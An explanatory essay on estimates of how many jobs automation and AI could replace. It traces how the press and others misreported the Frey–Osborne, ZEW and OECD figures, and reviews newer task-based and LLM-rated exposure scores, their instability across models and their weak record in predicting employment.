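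The Economist reached "nearly half" by adding the 14% of jobs at high risk of automation to the 32% with a risk between 50% and 70%, and converted the total into 210 million jobs. The sum, 46%, is a fair count of the jobs that are more likely than not to be automatable according to the model. But it isn't comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47%, which the article cites just before, because that figure counts only jobs with a risk above 70%.

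Other outlets treated the same paper as good news. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) and Comms Business' *AI job displacement fears overstated say OECD* both compared the 14%, an average over 32 countries, with the earlier 47%, which covered only the United States. The comparable US figure, 10%, would have made the contrast stronger. But the drop came from a different way of using the old labels, not from evidence that machines were less capable than the experts had thought.

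The OECD added to the confusion with a policy brief heading that was both reassuring and alarming. It said that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation" while many others would change significantly. The OECD also described jobs with an automatability between 50% and 70% as facing significant change, which is a doubtful reading of the scores. A score of 60% reflects uncertainty about which label fits a job, not how much of the job will change. The Italian news agency ANSA went further in *Labour* (2018), describing the median of 48% as the chance of a job being "fully or partly automated".

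A year later, reports of the figures included a time frame. The Daily Mail reported in April 2019 that nearly half of all jobs could disappear or change radically within two decades. ISSA's summary of the article, *Nearly half of ALL jobs could be lost or radically transformed* (2019), made the firmer claim that 14% of jobs "will be fully automated" in 20 years. The OECD itself had given a similar period in its *Employment Outlook 2019*, published that week, which said that 14% of jobs could disappear in the next 15 to 20 years, although Nedelkoska and Quintini's method does not measure time.

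The press usually reported the top of McKinsey's range. Futurism's *McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America's Workforce by 2030* said 800 million jobs could be lost worldwide. A memo by MIT Work of the Future, a university task force, quotes another headline saying that robots "may steal" that many jobs in 13 years. Neither headline mentioned that the bottom of the range was close to zero.

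### Whose 9%?

Many readers made a different mistake with the ZEW estimate and took it for the OECD's own. Arntz and colleagues had published it in the OECD's series of working papers on social, employment and migration questions. *A key topical issue 22*, a text that Boyd (2017) posted on a blog, stated that the OECD "predicts" a serious threat to 9% of jobs. This misattributes the estimate and wrongly treats it as a prediction. The series makes studies prepared for use within the OECD available to a wider public. Its papers name their principal writers and carry a notice that they do not represent the organisation's official views.

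In January 2018 MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* collected forecasts in a table titled "Predicted Jobs Automation Will Create and Destroy". The table attributed to the OECD a forecast of 13,594,320 US jobs destroyed, with no date. The magazine explained that it had extrapolated some of the numbers from percentages, and this one is 9% of about 151 million jobs. The table thus turned a rough share of jobs that machines could technically do into a count of lost jobs, given to the nearest ten. The accompanying text applied the 9% to "the organization's 21 member countries", but the OECD had 35 members at the time, of which ZEW had studied 21.

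Frey and Osborne's 47% is not in the table. They asked the magazine to remove it because their study does not estimate how many jobs will be lost or when. The table still includes ZEW's 9%, although ZEW's study does not estimate these either.

In their reply of April 2018, Frey and Osborne misattributed the 9% to researchers at the University of Mannheim, which is in the same city as ZEW but separate from it. That month, in the item that Christian reprinted, MIT Technology Review again credited the 9% to the OECD and presented the 14% as coming from the organisation's latest report. Its readers could easily have concluded that the OECD had raised its own estimate by half in two years.

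## How researchers measure exposure now

Glenda Quintini co-wrote the paper behind the OECD's 14% estimate. Lassébie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, later surveyed AI experts about what machines can do across roughly 100 skills and abilities. They then used O\*NET to see which of these each occupation requires, so nobody had to decide whether a whole occupation was automatable.

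Even in the occupations most at risk, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. Lassébie and Quintini concluded that these jobs would change rather than disappear completely. That is probably right for most occupations, but individual workers may still lose their jobs, since a firm that automates a quarter of the work of four people may need only three of them. The experts also thought that machines could now replicate several high-level cognitive skills. Highly skilled occupations were still rated less at risk because they also require skills that are still hard to automate.

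### Scoring tasks

Many researchers now measure exposure, the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone loses a job. The most widely used scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a project led by a team at OpenAI. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Exposure Scores* that a task counts as exposed if access to a language-model tool would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. People and a language model both judged the tasks in O\*NET. By this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

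The 19% figure measures exposure, so it does not update the 47% or 9% estimates of automatable jobs. Someone who can write reports in half the time has an exposed task, but the employer may respond by asking for more reports.

Researchers mostly trace the practice of scoring tasks instead of jobs to work older than ZEW's side of the dispute. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (*Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026) and Henseke, Davies and colleagues (*Nine Raters, One Index*, 2025) both credit the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 analysed how computers affect routine and non-routine tasks. Lassébie and Quintini come closer to responding explicitly to the dispute, because they justify rating skills by contrasting it with rating "entire occupations". But their criticism applies to Frey and Osborne's labels, which ZEW's estimate also depends on.

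Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Mert Demirer and co-authors in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. The idea resembles Frey and Osborne's 2018 objection that ZEW took the existing division of work as given. Scores that treat each task separately have the same weakness.

### Differences within occupations

Most of the new scores also break an occupation into tasks but then give everyone in it the same score, whereas ZEW's distinctive step was to let scores differ between workers in the same occupation. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), a statistical paper that combines several sources of exposure scores, lists the use of one score per occupation among the limitations of its own results.

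Henseke and colleagues are an exception. They used a survey in which 5,784 British workers rated how important up to 44 activities were in their jobs. Nine language models then rated each activity in each of 25 broad occupational groups, estimating how likely it was that generative AI could save at least a quarter of the time. A worker's exposure is

Gᵢ = Σₖ Iₖᵢgₒₖ / Σₖ Iₖᵢ

Here gₒₖ is the rating of activity *k* in occupational group *o*, and Iₖᵢ is the importance, from 0 to 1, that worker *i* gives that activity. Two workers in the same group can therefore differ in exposure only if they rate the importance of activities differently.

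The differences between groups of workers came almost entirely from their occupations. Graduates ranked 25 percentile points higher in exposure than people whose education ended at secondary level, but only 2.7 points higher when both groups worked in the same detailed occupation. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, and 99.6% of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations. Spitz-Oener had found the opposite for routine mental tasks in Germany.

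These results fit Frey and Osborne's view that differences within occupations are minor, but they are not a strong test of it. The 44 activities are general ones, such as solving problems, and account for only about a third of working hours. Everyone in a broad occupational group also gets the same rating for an activity, which limits how much the scores can vary. And two groups can have similar averages even if the individuals in them differ a lot.

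Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019) gives a separate reason to doubt ZEW's explanation. They thought the 9% mainly reflected PIAAC's broad occupational groups and limited set of tasks, which hide differences between occupations. The British study does not resolve this, because its survey questions are also general.

### Rankings are steadier than totals

Using a language model to rate tasks is cheap, but the results can depend heavily on which model researchers use. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the standard rubric and identical tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. According to Lund and colleagues, the models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that combine mental and physical work. Yin's article for a general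 audience, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), reported a comparison of four models in which the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%.

Newer models sometimes agree more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three of them rate nearly 18,000 tasks with a different rubric, and their average scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100. Their scores correlated at over 0.9 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 among tasks that remained after an initial screen for physical work. Much of the agreement between exposure measures may therefore come from the easy judgement that a chatbot cannot do physical work.

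Henseke and colleagues found that their nine models ranked activities fairly consistently, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Changing the rubric to require that AI save half the time instead of a quarter reduced the share from 29% to 4% but left workers in nearly the same order. The Austrian comparison of binary and fractional models had shown the same pattern. Henseke and colleagues therefore used only workers' ranks in their analysis and reported every result for all nine models.

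A model can also give different exposure labels when asked the same question again. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that changing only a setting that controls randomness altered more than 20% of a model's labels. When they supplied news articles, research abstracts and details of the workplace, fewer than 1.6% changed. The added evidence makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

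In November 2026, the same team's *Who Counts as Exposed?* examined how much measures of exposure depend on researchers' own choices. It uses seven models and the categories of Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could halve the time it takes, 0 if AI could not, and δ, usually one half, if halving the time would require further software or the ability to interpret images.

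For an invented occupation in which 30% of working time goes on directly exposed tasks and another 40% on tasks that need further software, exposure is

0.30 + δ × 0.40

The occupation's exposure is 30% if δ is 0, 50% if δ is one half and 70% if δ is 1. If "exposed" means at least 50%, the choice of δ determines whether the occupation counts as exposed, even though the work and the technology stay the same.

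Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their models' scores to fit data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. With the weight δ set to one half, the resulting index gave a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores did, but with δ at 0 it gave a higher one. They regard the weight as a choice "that no data can settle". Henseke and colleagues estimated it from workers' reports of using AI and got about a third, although for six of their nine models the margin of error included one half. Their estimate reflects current use and doesn't determine how much credit to give to software that nobody has built.

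The usage data also have problems. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had recorded use above the reporting threshold. Anthropic's measure also sets a task's use to zero if the task's 2023 exposure score was below one half, so it cannot be used as an independent check on that score. Adjusting to these data moved exposure towards better-paid occupations, so the team also released an unadjusted version.

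Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes a more basic objection from Yin and colleagues, who call it "circular" to have AI assess itself. Henseke and colleagues found some evidence that this circularity does not have a large effect. The British index correlated almost equally with Eloundou and colleagues' scores from people (about 0.76) and from GPT-4 (about 0.75). Scores from people and models could still reflect the same mistaken beliefs about AI.

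### Do the scores predict what happens to jobs?

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full range of scores predicted growth somewhat better, with a rise in automatability from 0 to 100% associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth. But this fell to 2.7 points, and was no longer significant, once they controlled for the older distinctions between routine and non-routine work and between manual and mental work. Employment in routine mental occupations grew by about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% in the other groups.

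Personal care aides were one of the clearest errors in the scores. Frey and Osborne rated the job as high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Five years is a short period over which to test Frey and Osborne's scores, and they had not tried to forecast employment. Coelli and Borland acknowledged this and asked only whether the scores helped explain which occupations grew faster. The scores added little to economists' existing categories, although Frey and Osborne had called such categories inadequate for the newer technology.

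Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested exposure scores against monthly records from US state unemployment offices for 2010 to 2020. They calculated unemployment risk for each broad occupational group by dividing the number of people receiving benefits by the number receiving benefits or in work. ZEW's scores explained 10.7% of the variation in this risk, more than any other single measure, compared with 0.1% for Frey and Osborne's.

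Unemployment has many causes besides automation, so unemployment figures don't by themselves show that ZEW was right about automation. ZEW's model used education and pay as inputs, and both are related to unemployment regardless of what machines can do. Education alone is probably not the explanation, since the share of graduates in an occupation explained under 2% of the variation.

The scores also had little in common, with one score explaining, on average, only 11% of the variation in another. Frank and colleagues therefore combined twelve of them, which together explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk. A model using occupations' skills, education, state and season explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.

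Frank and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but the weights in their combined model make this harder to accept. ZEW's score has a positive weight, while the scores from Frey and Osborne and from Eloundou and colleagues have negative weights. Higher scores on those two measures therefore predict lower unemployment once the other variables are in the model. The combined model may be useful for predicting unemployment without measuring the effect of automation, and the study does not establish cause. Its data also end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

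More recent studies disagree about how AI has affected employment. Lund and colleagues report that Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee updated exposure scores as AI improved and compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Dominski and Lee found that employment fell and unemployment rose in more exposed US occupations. In *AI and jobs* (2025), Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues review research that found US companies adopting AI cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%.

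AI's effect on British job adverts is hard to isolate. Henseke and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, occupations 30 percentile points higher in exposure had about 10% fewer live adverts, relative to other occupations. But this relative decline began before the release, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. When the researchers looked at new adverts and allowed for a separate trend in jobs suited to home working, the decline disappeared. With seven of the nine models' scores, more exposed occupations had significantly more new adverts than expected.

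Yin and colleagues found the same problem with US counties. One model's scores linked exposure to a significant fall in employment, while another's linked it to a rise too small to distinguish from zero. Yin's article for IZA described the second result as predicting "employment gains", which is stronger than the paper supports.

### Judgements from 2013

The 47%, 9% and 14% estimates are dated mainly because all three rely on expert labels from 2013. Newer surveys of workers would not fix this, because those labels would still determine which activities count as automatable.

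Coelli and Borland already doubted some of these judgements in 2019. The experts labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and advising managers. The experts also had to assume that big data was available, but gathering information is an important part of many jobs, including 12 of the 13 non-routine mental occupations they labelled automatable.

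Frey and Osborne's theory treats perception and manipulation as a bottleneck to automation, but these had no clear relation to the labels. In their final scores, occupations that demand more dexterity even tended to be more automatable. This suggests that the labels did not follow their theory very closely.

Some of Coelli and Borland's objections are also out of date. They thought accountants were safer than the label implied, partly because AI was not expected to interpret information. In the British ratings, reading and writing long documents are among the activities most exposed to generative AI. The British index has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's scores, so occupations that they considered safe tend to be more exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, describes the same shift in exposure from routine, low-paid jobs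 to analytical and managerial ones. Exposure includes work that AI merely speeds up, so these jobs are not necessarily the most automatable now, but the old ranking is a poor guide to where AI will change work.

Persuasion is the clearest example of a bottleneck that has weakened. Frey and Osborne's model included it as one of nine variables, and in ZEW's model, time spent influencing people lowered a worker's score. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

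This weakens ZEW's argument that contact with people protects jobs. ZEW used Frey and Osborne's scores to estimate which activities were protective, so it had no evidence of its own that machines could not do this part of people's work. If persuading people no longer requires a person, many workers' scores are low partly because of an outdated assumption, so the 9% estimate is probably too low.

To correct the figure, experts would have to judge the occupations again, including lawyers, fashion designers and economists, whom they had all labelled as not automatable. Deleting persuasion from the model would not be enough, because occupations that demand persuasion also tend to demand originality and other social skills. Coelli and Borland could not detect a separate effect of persuasion when they fitted a simpler model to the 70 labels.

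Contact with people may still protect jobs for other reasons. Patients may want a human nurse, and some work requires someone to be physically present. But automatability concerns only whether a machine could do the job, so a customer's preference for a person doesn't reduce it. The preference affects whether firms will use the machine, so that part of ZEW's case now belongs with its argument that firms adopt technology slowly.

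The argument about slow adoption may need revising too. ZEW's evidence was that few German firms had started networked manufacturing projects, which managers have to plan and pay for. Henseke and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Arntz and co-authors, say generative AI spreads partly because workers decide for themselves to use it. By early 2026, 36% of UK workers and 43% of US workers reported using it at work.
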